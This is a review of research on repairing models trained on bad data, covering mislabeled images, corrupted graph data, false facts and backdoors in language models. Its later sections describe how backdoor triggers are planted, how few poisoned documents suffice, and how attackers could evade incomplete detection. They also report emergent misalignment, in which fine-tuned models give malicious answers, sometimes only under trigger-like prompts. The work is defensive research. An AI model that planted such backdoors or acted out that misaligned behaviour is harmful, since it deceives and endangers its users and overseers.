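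Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. The unrepaired model scored exactly 95.11% in both of the first two rows, although the second dataset has 15,000 fewer genuine CIFAR-10 pictures. Perhaps the same model served as the baseline for both. If it had trained on more genuine pictures than the retrained models, the comparison would exaggerate the harm from deletion. The last row is stranger, because retraining should give about the same accuracy there as in the second row, but the reported figures differ by 15 points. With 60% bad data in either form, deleting all of it leaves 20,000 correctly labeled pictures.

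The test also can't detect errors on pictures outside the ten classes, because it measures accuracy only on pictures that belong to them. If many photographs of golfers have the label "tiger", a model may learn to classify golfers as tigers and still classify every real animal correctly. Whether to keep open-set examples therefore depends on what pictures the model will receive in use. If many will fall outside the ten classes, the developer could add a "none of these" class and relabel the open-set examples with it, which turns them into useful training data.

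### What new labels cost, and how good they are

At five seconds a picture, a person needs about an hour and a half to relabel 1,000 pictures. If a fifth of Food-101N is mislabeled, relabeling those pictures would take 86 hours of work, while retraining without them took seven hours of computing. Relabeling all the errors in a large collection only makes sense if the developer also wants the corrected data for other purposes. A small number of correct labels can still be worth collecting. On Clothing1M, fine-tuning on 1,000 correct labels did better than CUTS.

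New labels also contain errors. Relabeling produces a higher share of correct labels than deletion only if the new labels are more accurate than the ones deletion would leave. In the ten-label example with one known error, two of the other nine labels are wrong, so relabeling beats deletion on average if the annotator errs less than 22% of the time. Once all three errors are known, deletion leaves only correct labels, so any relabeling mistake makes the share lower than deletion would. A real classifier can tolerate more relabeling errors than this comparison suggests, because training on more varied pictures also improves it.

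The pictures on the list are probably harder to label than average, since someone has already mislabeled them, and even the two relabelings of ImageNet disagreed on 14% of the pictures. If the first annotators misread the guidelines, a second group with the same guidelines may make the same mistake. Some scanned pages in RVL-CDIP fit none of the 16 types, so any of the existing labels would have been wrong.

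On the other hand, a person who checks a flagged picture can see that its label is correct and keep it. None of the other treatments can do this, and random labeling usually replaces a correct label with a false one.

### Choosing a treatment

Deletion is usually enough when the errors are scattered through a large collection, because many correct examples of every kind remain. The ten-label example suggests that correcting the labels would add little. A developer who can't afford to retrain can fine-tune on the retain set, or try random labels if the errors seem to depend on the pictures and make up no more than about half of the data.

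Relabeling is worth the effort when the errors cover most or all of a recognizable group, such as one style of handwriting, one camera or one hospital's scans. Deletion would leave the model with little or no training data for that group. Because the examples share a feature, an annotator may be able to correct many labels with one decision, such as labeling every crossed seven "7". Relabeling also has an advantage when a class has few examples, or when the developer suspects that many more errors of the same kind remain in the data.

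Pushing the model away from the wrong labels suits cases where nobody can supply the correct ones and ruling out the wrong class leaves one plausible answer, as with two classes or the crossed sevens. The developer should use a loss that levels off and check accuracy on clean data during the repair. This is the riskiest of the four treatments if the list of mislabeled examples comes from a detector with many false alarms.

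For training pictures that belong to no class, the developer can first compare the model's accuracy with and without them in the training data, using a small clean test set that also includes pictures belonging to no class. If the training pictures do no measurable harm, leaving them in takes the least work.

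## Corrupted nodes and links in graph data

A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers or products in a shop, and links between them, such as citations or joint purchases. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node using its neighbors' features as well as its own, so bad data on one node can directly change what the network computes for others, in addition to affecting the parameters it learns. An image classifier processes each picture separately, so a mislabeled picture affects how it classifies others only through the learned parameters.

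### Message passing among five papers

A GNN stores a list of numbers for every node, called its representation. It starts with the node's own features, such as the words that a paper contains. Each layer then updates all the representations. Kolipaka (2025), in *Corrective Unlearning For Graph Neural Networks*, gives the general rule, which in simplified form is

hᵢ ← Update(hᵢ, Aggregate(messages from the neighbors of i))

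Here hᵢ is the representation of node i, Aggregate can be a sum or an average, and Update is often a small neural network layer. After the last layer, the network predicts each node's class from its representation.

Suppose papers A, B and C are about biology, and D and E are about physics. The correct links are A–B, B–C and D–E. Each paper has a single feature, which is 1 for biology and −1 for physics, and each layer replaces a paper's number with the average of its own number and its neighbors'. With the correct links, the numbers never change. Now someone adds a false link between C and D:

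| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After one layer | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| After two layers | 1 | 0.78 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

After two layers, the false link has also changed B and E, even though it isn't attached to either. A is three links away from D, so D's feature can't reach A in two layers. A network with n layers carries a node's features at most n links away.

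A wrong label spreads through training instead, because the messages between nodes don't include labels. Suppose the false link is gone and C is wrongly labeled "physics". After two layers, 5/12 of C's representation comes from its own features, 5/12 from B's and 1/6 from A's. Fitting the wrong label trains the network to classify this mixture as physics, and the representations of A and B are similar mixtures. If each paper contains a single word found in no other paper and the model is linear, a training step that raises C's physics score by 1 also raises B's by 0.93 and A's by 0.83, whereas without links neither would change.

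### Failure with every error known

Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, studied corrective unlearning on ten graph datasets of citations, co-authorship and joint purchases. The smallest has 2,120 nodes and the largest, OGB-arXiv, has 169,343. They used two main kinds of corruption:

- **False links.** They picked two classes and added links between nodes of one class and nodes of the other, which increased the number of links by between 0.8% and 34%.
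- **Swapped labels.** They ran the interclass confusion test on two classes, which gave between 1.5% and 39% of the training nodes a wrong label.

Most GNNs rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class, and both attacks undermine it. The affected domain is the two chosen classes.

Four existing graph unlearning methods mostly failed to raise corrected accuracy, even when given all the bad nodes or links. On Cora, a citation network with seven classes, a model trained on swapped labels classified 42% of the affected test papers correctly. Two of the graph methods, GNNDelete and MEGU, reduced this to 30% and 32%. SCRUB, which was not designed for graphs, reduced it to 29%.

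Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that MEGU and SCRUB fail because they keep the outputs for the remaining nodes close to those of the faulty model, which preserves the errors that have spread to neighbors. Another method, UtU, cuts the known false links only when the model makes predictions, so the weights learned from those links stay the same. GNNDelete did reasonably well in some settings, but it lowered retain accuracy on Cora by 10.9 points in the test with false links.

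The failure depends on the kind of corruption. In an earlier experiment in Kolipaka's thesis, an attack that added 50 nodes with a trigger in their features had a success rate of 98.5% on Cora. When all of these nodes were known, MEGU cut the rate to 9.2% and SCRUB cut it to zero.

### How Cognac works

Kolipaka and colleagues' own method, Cognac, needs the graph, the faulty model and some known bad nodes. If the errors are false links, it treats the nodes at both ends of each known link as the known nodes. It then works as follows:

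1. **Find the affected neighbors.** Flip the features of the known nodes, so that every 0 becomes 1 and every 1 becomes 0. Run the network with the old and the flipped features, and select the few percent of other nodes whose outputs change most.
2. **Move their representations.** Train the network to make each selected node less similar to the known bad nodes and more similar to its other neighbors.
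3. **Ascend.** Take a step that raises the loss on the known nodes' recorded labels.
4. **Descend.** Take an ordinary training step on the remaining nodes. Alternate steps 3 and 4 several times, then return to step 2.

If C is the known bad paper in the five-paper graph without the false link, flipping its features can change the outputs for A and B but not for D and E.

The second step minimizes a contrastive loss. For a selected node v, a neighbor p outside the forget set and a known bad node n, it is

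−log σ(z_v · z_p) − log σ(−z_v · z_n)

where z is a node's representation and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The product z_v · z_p is large when the two representations are similar. If both products are 2, the loss is about 2.25. Reducing the second to −2 cuts the loss to 0.25. The first term keeps v near its other neighbors, since pushing alone could ruin the representations. Kolipaka and colleagues prove that this training separates the two products, but only under the assumption of a convex loss, which neural networks don't generally have. Their measurements on Cora do show the separation growing.

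The ascent and descent steps use separate optimizers with their own learning rates. An optimizer such as Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, so a shared one would mix gradients from opposing objectives. In the paper's first version, *A Cognac shot to forget bad memories* (2024), alternating the steps with one optimizer gave 38.3% corrected accuracy on Cora at α = 0.25, compared with 58.8% with two optimizers. For false links, the automatic search set the ascent learning rate close to zero, which makes sense because the labels were correct and there was nothing to unlearn from them.

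### Accuracy with few errors known

With only 5% of the errors identified, Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy on the affected classes and often beat retraining without the forget set. However, with a different type of GNN on Cora, SCRUB did about as well as Cognac at 5%.

The first version gives exact figures for swapped labels on OGB-arXiv. "Oracle" is a model trained on the full dataset with all labels correct. Each cell shows corrected accuracy followed by retain accuracy, in percent.

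| Method | α = 0.25 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.5 / 48.6 | 40.5 / 48.6 |
| Retraining | 54.9 / 46.3 | 59.1 / 44.4 |
| SCRUB | 54.5 / 49.2 | 49.2 / 48.9 |
| Cognac | 58.0 / 49.6 | 59.2 / 49.7 |
| Oracle | 66.8 / 49.2 | 66.8 / 49.2 |

At α = 0.25, Cognac recovered two thirds of the lost accuracy and retraining recovered 55%. Cognac's three-point lead is smaller than the five-point standard deviation of the retrained models. When all errors were known, the two methods were level on corrected accuracy. The published version, in which slightly more nodes are mislabeled, reports that Cognac leads retraining by more than 10% on this dataset.

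Kolipaka and colleagues describe Cognac as eight times as efficient as retraining. They limited every unlearning method to a quarter of the original training time.

Cognac sometimes beat the oracle on corrected accuracy, but this can come with lower accuracy on other classes. In one comparison on Cora, its corrected accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 71.1% for the oracle, but its retain accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 60.7%. A model can gain accuracy on two classes by predicting them more often. On CS, a co-authorship network, Cognac raised corrected accuracy from 44.3% to 79.3% but lowered retain accuracy from 89.8% to 82.3%.

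The researchers chose the settings in a way that encourages this trade-off. For each method, dataset, attack and value of α, they tried 100 combinations and kept the one with the best average of corrected and retain accuracy on validation nodes. The two affected classes therefore count as much in this average as all the others together.

Cognac also needed more than the known errors, because measuring corrected accuracy requires true labels. Cora had about 222 swapped labels, so knowing 5% of them means knowing 11 bad nodes, but the validation set had about 500 nodes. The other methods had the same validation set, so the comparison is fair. But a developer who knows only 11 bad nodes and has no clean validation set can expect worse results. A developer with several hundred correct labels could also train on them.

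### Do links spread the repair?

Links can spread a correction the same way they spread an error. In the five-paper graph, an ascent step that lowers C's physics score by 1 also lowers B's by 0.93. If B is mislabeled too, the step helps to correct it even though its error hasn't been identified. However, B's wrong label is still in the retain set, and each descent step on that label pushes both papers back toward physics. At α = 0.05, the retain set contains 19 undiscovered errors for every known one.

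Cognac's first two steps are meant to shift this balance. Kolipaka and colleagues say the search for affected neighbors finds bad nodes beyond the known ones. Their evidence is indirect, since they don't report how many of the selected nodes were undiscovered errors.

Their comparisons suggest that the graph steps help but don't account for the whole repair. On CS, ascent and descent alone closed half of the gap to the oracle, while the full method closed 76%. On Cora with swapped labels and α = 0.25, the figures were 54% and 83%. In the first version's tests on a network of Amazon products, the graph steps added little. Used alone, the contrastive step raised corrected accuracy on CS by only three points and lowered it on Cora by nine, possibly because the neighbors of a mislabeled node usually share its true class, so pushing them away from it can separate nodes of the same class.

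The evidence on how much the choice of neighbors matters is inconsistent. Picking them at random from within reach of the known nodes lowered corrected accuracy by about five points, so the choice seems to matter little. Yet using MEGU's selection rule reduced Cognac's result on Cora from 75.5% to 48.7%, which would make that rule much worse than random selection.

These tests also favor a repair that spreads through links. All the errors involve the same two classes, and nodes of the same class tend to be near one another (homophily), so an undiscovered error is often close to a known one. Errors scattered across many classes would be harder for such a repair to reach. In an n-layer network, two nodes more than 2n links apart share no inputs, so a training step on one affects the other only through the shared weights, as in an image classifier. Measuring how corrected accuracy changes with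 distance from the nearest known error would show how much the links contribute to the repair.

### Removing the label but keeping the node

A node with a wrong label usually still has correct features and links, which help the network classify neighboring nodes. Deleting the node removes these too. Kolipaka and colleagues compared deletion with removing the node only from the training loss, so that it still passes messages. The table gives corrected accuracy on Cora, in percent.

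| Method | α = 0.25, node deleted | α = 0.25, node kept | α = 1, node deleted | α = 1, node kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognac | 67.8 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 77.2 |
| Ascent and descent only | 58.8 | 61.7 | 54.3 | 63.7 |
| SCRUB | 60.7 | 45.7 | 29.0 | 41.1 |
| MEGU | 33.4 | 40.8 | 32.1 | 41.2 |
| GNNDelete | 50.2 | 35.2 | 30.2 | 21.9 |

When all errors were known, keeping the nodes helped every method except GNNDelete. At α = 0.25, the results were mixed. Deleting a node removes links that the network was trained to use, which helps explain why corrected accuracy sometimes fell as developers identified more errors.

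A repair can also give the node a new label. *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution* (2026) trains a GNN on the nodes that seem clean and uses its predictions to relabel the suspicious ones. Relabeling these nodes instead of discarding them made little difference at low noise levels but significantly improved accuracy at high ones. If the prediction matches the old label, the method assigns the second most likely class, so the label always changes. A correctly labeled node flagged by mistake therefore always gets a wrong label.

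### Graphs without homophily, and later methods

Kolipaka and colleagues mainly tested graphs with homophily, where linked nodes usually belong to the same class, and Cognac's contrastive step assumes this. If linked nodes usually belong to different classes, pulling a node toward its neighbors could make matters worse. The attacks were not designed to avoid detection, and nobody combined false links with wrong labels or designed an attack against Cognac itself.

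Jain, Kalvani and colleagues (2026) included two graphs without homophily in their benchmark of deletion methods, *Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?* After deleting 10% of the nodes, Cognac reached 45% and 51% accuracy on these graphs, while retrained models reached 43% and 41%. Cognac therefore doesn't necessarily fail on such graphs, but the deleted nodes were not corrupted, so the test is little evidence of how well it repairs the effects of corruption. Jain and colleagues conclude that most graph unlearning methods are not yet practical for large graphs.

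Several later methods remove only known errors. *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025) improved accuracy by unlearning nodes whose labels the researchers had shifted, but they gave the method those nodes to unlearn. *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning* (2026) uses a model that the developer can update by solving a system of linear equations again. Whether the developer deletes labels, features, links or whole nodes, the result is exactly what retraining would give, so it keeps the effect of every error left in the graph.

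*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) presents a backdoor defense that allows for incomplete detection of poisoned nodes. It trains a classifier on the graph without the detected nodes while raising the loss for the attacker's label on those nodes. Raising this loss is meant to weaken the association between trigger and label for poisoned nodes that the detector missed, much as Cognac's ascent step does.

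Links can also help find wrong labels when the developer knows of none. *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (2026) scores each node by how strongly nodes of different classes influence it through the graph. It treats a high score as a sign that the node's label is wrong and uses the predictions for neighboring nodes to correct it. But those predictions can share the same error, as may happen when many labels have been swapped between two classes. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) repeatedly corrects labels that language models assigned to graph nodes. The corrections raised the total number of correct labels in nine of ten settings, although individual changes could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

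## Language models trained on false facts or hidden triggers

In the image and graph experiments, each example has one label from a short list. A language model instead writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. During training, every token acts as the label for the text before it, and the loss on a document is

L(θ) = −average over t of log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

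If a web page gives the wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, only a few of its tokens are bad labels. The model learns grammar and perhaps some true facts from the rest, so most labels in a forget set of false documents are good.

It is also harder to measure whether a repair worked in a language model than in an image classifier. People can ask about a birthplace in many ways, and both the town and the country may be acceptable answers. Ruling out the false answer leaves a whole vocabulary of alternatives, compared with nine when classifying images into ten classes.

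### False facts about 50 people

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025), in *RESTOR*, tested whether unlearning false documents brings back what a model knew before. They used Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. Collect 1,051 facts about 50 well-known people from the public database Wikidata, and measure how many the model gets right.
2. Replace some of the facts with plausible false ones. Have GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person and up to 25 true facts about unrelated subjects such as countries.
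3. Train the model on these passages.
4. Run an unlearning method with all the passages as the forget set and general web text as the retain set. Neither set states the correct facts about the 50 people.
5. Ask the model about each fact three times, and have GPT-3.5 judge the answers by majority.

The judge was right in 94 of the 100 cases the researchers checked by hand. In one printed example, GPT-3.5 appears to have wrongly rejected the Bharat Ratna as an award Mandela received. India gave it to him in 1990.

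Two of the unlearning methods are gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which REM also uses. The third, KL, pushes the model's token probabilities on the passages away from those of the corrupted model. The table shows accuracy in percent. The original model scored 65.8%.

| True facts per passage | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
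| 10 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 42.0 | 63.4 |
| 25 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |

NPO recovered 91% of the lost accuracy in the last row without using any correct facts about these people. Gradient ascent made the model worse in every row.

The setup makes recovery easier than it might be in practice. Rezaei and colleagues trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The original knowledge was therefore still in the frozen parameters, and setting the added ones to zero would have restored it completely. If the false documents had been in the original training data, the model would have no such earlier state to return to.

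### Why forgetting the false answer may not restore the true one

Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model (with 20 true facts per passage) got wrong. After gradient ascent, the model answered 21% of them correctly, kept the false answer for 12% and gave a new wrong answer to 66%. After NPO, it answered 73% correctly.

The formula for the gradient helps explain the new wrong answers. Let pₖ be the probability of answer k, and treat each answer as one token. A gradient ascent step of size λ changes the model's raw scores as follows:

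- The false answer's score falls by λ(1 − p_false).
- Every other answer's score rises by λpₖ.

Suppose the corrupted model gives "musician" a probability of 0.80 as Mandela's occupation, "writer" 0.08 and "politician" 0.05. Each unlearning step raises the score of "writer" more than that of "politician", so "writer" will replace "musician" as the most probable answer. The true answer, "politician", would do so only if it had started out more probable than the other alternatives. This is only a rough guide, because real training changes shared parameters rather than individual scores.

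Recovery with NPO was more common for properties that the original model answered well, such as citizenship and languages spoken. Causes of death and awards were usually not recoverable. This does fit the explanation, because a model that never gave an answer high probability is less likely to still rank it second.

NPO also pushes only against the known text, but its push weakens as the loss grows, as it does in REM. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability in the corrupted model. NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent, multiplied by

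2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where β is a setting. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the token's probability has fallen to a tenth, and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. Gradient ascent keeps pushing and damages other knowledge. Among questions that even the corrupted model answered correctly, gradient ascent spoiled 32% and NPO 4%.

The true statements in the forget set cause some of that damage. Each passage has 20 true facts and five false ones, so gradient ascent mostly pushes the model away from correct statements. When Rezaei and colleagues used only the false facts as the forget set, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 47.5% after gradient ascent and from 42.0% to 57.7% after KL. Accuracy after NPO fell slightly, to 60.5%. A developer who uses one of the cruder methods would therefore do better to isolate the false sentences first.

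The size of the gains varies more than the ranking of the methods. When Rezaei and colleagues used different prompts to write another set of false passages, even gradient ascent recovered about half of the loss. On another model, Mistral 7B, NPO recovered only 44%.

None of the methods worked in a harsher test. Rezaei and colleagues took about 3,100 Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with those of five target people. For example, a passage about the film *Dreamgirls* named the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau instead of Beyoncé. Accuracy on questions about the five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%. The passages contradict one another about each person, so there is no single false answer to suppress.

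All of these tests assume that the developer has found every false document, but one side result suggests that a partial list might also help. When the passages contained false facts about only 25 of the people, accuracy fell by 17.7 percentage points on those people and by 14.7 points on the other 25. The model had evidently learned something general about how to answer such questions, as well as the individual falsehoods. Unlearning the documents about some people might therefore help with the others, but Rezaei and colleagues don't report testing this.

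### Triggers that move to another class

Gradient ascent can also redirect a backdoor in a text classifier. If the trigger no longer leads to the attacker's class, it may lead to a different wrong one, which Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, call trigger shifting. Their own method, TICU, trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. For each clean text it creates a copy with the trigger and minimizes

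L_clean + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) + 0.1(1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05‖θ − θ⁰‖²

Here p and q are the class probabilities without and with the trigger, h and h′ are the model's internal representations of the two texts, and θ⁰ are the poisoned model's parameters. If the trigger lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.05, the two divergences add up to 5.3. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text, so the matching also gives triggered texts the right class.

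To find the trigger, Chapagain and colleagues use a program that groups the training texts by their internal representations and flags small, compact groups. They then look for words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in the flagged texts. Like CUTS, TICU builds its own triggered examples, so it needs enough poisoned examples to recognize the trigger but not a complete list. But Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how much of the poison the program found, so their results don't show how few examples are enough. TICU also needs clean training data, and any poison left in it would work against the repair.

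The experiments covered five models with up to 7 billion parameters, three datasets and three attacks, for a total of 45 combinations. The main measure was the gap in accuracy on triggered texts between the repaired model and one trained only on clean data. TICU had a smaller gap than the strongest rival method in 30 of the 45 combinations.

The largest improvement was on film reviews with HiddenKiller, an attack that uses an unusual sentence structure as its trigger. With Llama-2 7B, the gap was 0.36 points after TICU and 12.10 after NPO. However, NPO's gap had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs, so the average depends heavily on one or two bad runs.

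The same case shows why attack success rate alone is not enough to judge a repair. The attacker wanted negative reviews classified as positive. This happened to only 6% of the triggered negative reviews after NPO, compared with 20% after TICU, so NPO looks better by attack success rate. But NPO's overall accuracy on triggered reviews was just 67%. If half of the reviews are positive, the model must have classified about 60% of the triggered positive ones as negative, which means the trigger now had the opposite effect. Measured by attack success rate, TICU beat the strongest rival in only 17 of the 45 combinations.

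TICU also failed in some cases. With the HiddenKiller attack on news topics, the repaired Mistral model classified 46.8% of triggered texts correctly, compared with 78.5% for a clean model, and no rival method did better than TICU.

### Removing one backdoor and losing others

TICU targets a trigger that the developer has found. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether removing a known backdoor also weakens others that nobody has targeted. They used six models from three families: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, each in one small version and one with 8 billion parameters. Each trigger is a sequence of three uncommon words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The eight backdoors fall into four pairs:

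- continue in French, or in German
- describe something positive, or something negative
- write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- write only in capitals, or only in lowercase

Bouger and colleagues inserted all eight backdoors into Qwen3 and Llama 3 with 50 steps of further training on web text, in which 1% of the examples carried each backdoor. To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 steps on new texts, adding its trigger to 1% of them but keeping each text's normal continuation. At 1,024 texts a step, that is about 200 triggered texts. This amounts to relabeling an image of a truck with a trigger patch as "truck" and leaving the patch in place. None of the methods that failed to remove the backdoor from GPT-2 used triggered texts with correct answers.

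They then appended each trigger to 1,000 unused texts and checked what the model wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The language and letter-case backdoors influenced each other. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged.

Ordinary forgetting was not the cause, because in a control run, twenty training steps on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors. Removing backdoors barely affected general ability, but the further training that inserted them reduced it. For the smaller Qwen3 model, that training lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.3% to 54.0%, and removing any one backdoor then changed the score by less than half a point.

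The two fixed-sentence backdoors kept working nearly every time unless Bouger and colleagues targeted them directly, even though removing them weakened some of the other backdoors. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style or language. Removing the fixed-sentence backdoors would then alter parts of the network that other backdoors also use, while removing the others would not change enough of what the fixed-sentence backdoors rely on. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

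### Measuring how similar two removals are

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compare how two removals change the model's activations. For each component ℓ of the network, they measure how much its output changes, on average, for texts that end with a given trigger. Call this shift s_ℓ. The distance between removals A and B is

D(A, B) = Σ |s_ℓ(A) − s_ℓ(B)|, summed over all components

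Suppose directly removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. Another removal that shifts them by 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10 is 0.05 away from the direct removal. One that shifts them by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01 is 0.38 away and, on this theory, should leave the French backdoor working.

The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was 0.88 to 0.95 for the Qwen3 and Llama models, and about 0.7 for Gaperon. A backdoor usually stayed fully active until the distance fell below some threshold, then quickly stopped working.

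This is weaker evidence of a cause than the correlations suggest. Bouger and colleagues measure activations at the last token before the model starts its answer. Any training that stops the model from answering in French has to change those activations, probably in much the same components, so the small distance may simply be a result of the suppression. The measure also compares how far each component moved but not in which direction. And developers can't use it to detect an unknown backdoor, because its reference is the successful removal of that same backdoor.

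### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Bouger and colleagues propose a defense based on these results. A developer could plant some harmless backdoors during training and remove them later, in the hope that the removal also disables any that an attacker has planted. The developer would not need to find any of the poisoned documents, and could also apply the method to a finished model of doubtful origin.

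The tests with Gaperon come closest to this situation. Its developers had deliberately put French and German triggers into the original training data, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors afterward. Removing one of those six, the lowercase backdoor, weakened both the French and German backdoors. So the effect doesn't depend on inserting all the backdoors at the same time.

But the proposal assumes that attackers choose backdoors similar to the planted ones. All eight triggers in the main experiments are sequences of three rare words, so the model may have learned to ignore that kind of sequence in general. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and tested one exception, replacing the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, though removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.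 They attribute the limited transfer to the choice of pair, since the letter-case backdoors had interacted more strongly with the French one, but a single pair is too little evidence to tell.

The paper notes that an attacker who knows about the defense could also design a backdoor whose removal requires very different changes. Even without such a design, a backdoor that uses a fixed sentence would have survived most of the removals in these experiments. The developer couldn't check whether an unknown backdoor still works, because testing it requires its trigger.

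### A few hundred documents among millions

The main attack that Souly and colleagues tested makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the poison a developer must find. Suppose that 100 leftover documents are harmless, as they were here, and that the developer deletes the others and retrains. If the attacker planted N documents, the identified fraction has to be at least

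α = 1 − 100/N

The fraction of planted documents that must be found is 0.6 for 250 documents, 0.9 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 10,000. An attacker can therefore make an incomplete search useless by planting more documents than the attack needs. These numbers apply to one simple behavior, and other behaviors may take more or fewer documents.

Model size doesn't appear in this formula, but it determines how hard the poisoned documents are to find. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the collection contains about 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. Someone inspecting documents at random would therefore have to read about a million, on average, to find one that is poisoned. A detector that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag about 260,000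 clean documents.

Adding clean data does little to remove backdoors either. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack required. Further training on clean text did weaken a language-switching backdoor, but slowly, over more than 1,700 steps, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Bouger and colleagues' control run probably stopped too early to show such an effect. Their 20 steps with a known trigger suggest that a few hundred well-chosen examples can weaken a backdoor more than a large amount of ordinary text.

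### Wrong answers that change a model's general conduct

Besides teaching false facts, bad fine-tuning data can make a model behave badly in other areas. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on 6,000 wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or other subjects.

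The researchers measured misalignment with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers also read a sample of the high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

Repair took very few examples. After GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, 35 training steps on secure code cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single borderline case. (The paper reports 120 examples, though 35 batches of four make 140.) The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

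These scores measure the model's general behavior but not the original fault. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. On a broader set of tests, all the misaligned behaviors declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. A developer who checked only the 44 questions would have missed both problems.

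To explain the quick reversal, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into separate features, and found one feature that is active in text by morally dubious characters. This feature was more active than before in every misaligned model they examined. If the bad answers mainly strengthen a character the model had already learned in earlier training, a few good answers may be enough to weaken it again. In the terms used for image classifiers, the bad examples have high statistical regularity, so a correction based on a few of them also works on the rest.

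Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found direct support for this account in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. When they weakened single features of this kind in four open-weight models, misalignment fell to nearly its original level. They also traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. A developer looking for the cause should therefore probably check the question-and-answer data first.

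### Repairs that hold only on ordinary questions

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of repair with prompts that resemble the bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On eight standard questions, misaligned answers almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, misaligned answers were about ten times as common.

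That is still only 0.41%, or about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from three models), compared with about one without the coding prompt. The repair therefore removed most of the problem but not all of it.

Mixing good and bad data from the start was much worse. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the others were harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions but to 22.3% of those with the coding prompt. In another test, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests that mentioned boredom on a fishing trip, and to none that mentioned a road trip.

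These mixtures resemble the data that remains after an incomplete search. A developer who deletes most of the insecure code and retrains may get a model that passes the usual tests and misbehaves only when a prompt looks like the examples the developer missed. The leftover data works much like a backdoor, although no attacker chose a trigger. Training on good examples after the bad ones left far less of this hidden misbehavior than training on the mixtures did, but the two experiments also differ in how much bad data the models saw, so the comparison is inexact.

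### What has been tried on large models

The largest models that researchers have repaired in these experiments are GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. In each case, the researchers introduced the bad data themselves in a short round of fine-tuning. They then repaired the model by fine-tuning it further on good examples, without having to identify any of the bad ones.

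Researchers have repaired damage from the original training only in much smaller models. The clearest case is Gaperon, with at most 8 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues studied the attack by poisoning the original training of models with up to 13 billion parameters, but didn't test whether it survives the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. Rezaei and colleagues say their set of 3,000 passages is small compared with real deployments, and that success on it is probably necessary for success on harder cases but doesn't guarantee it.

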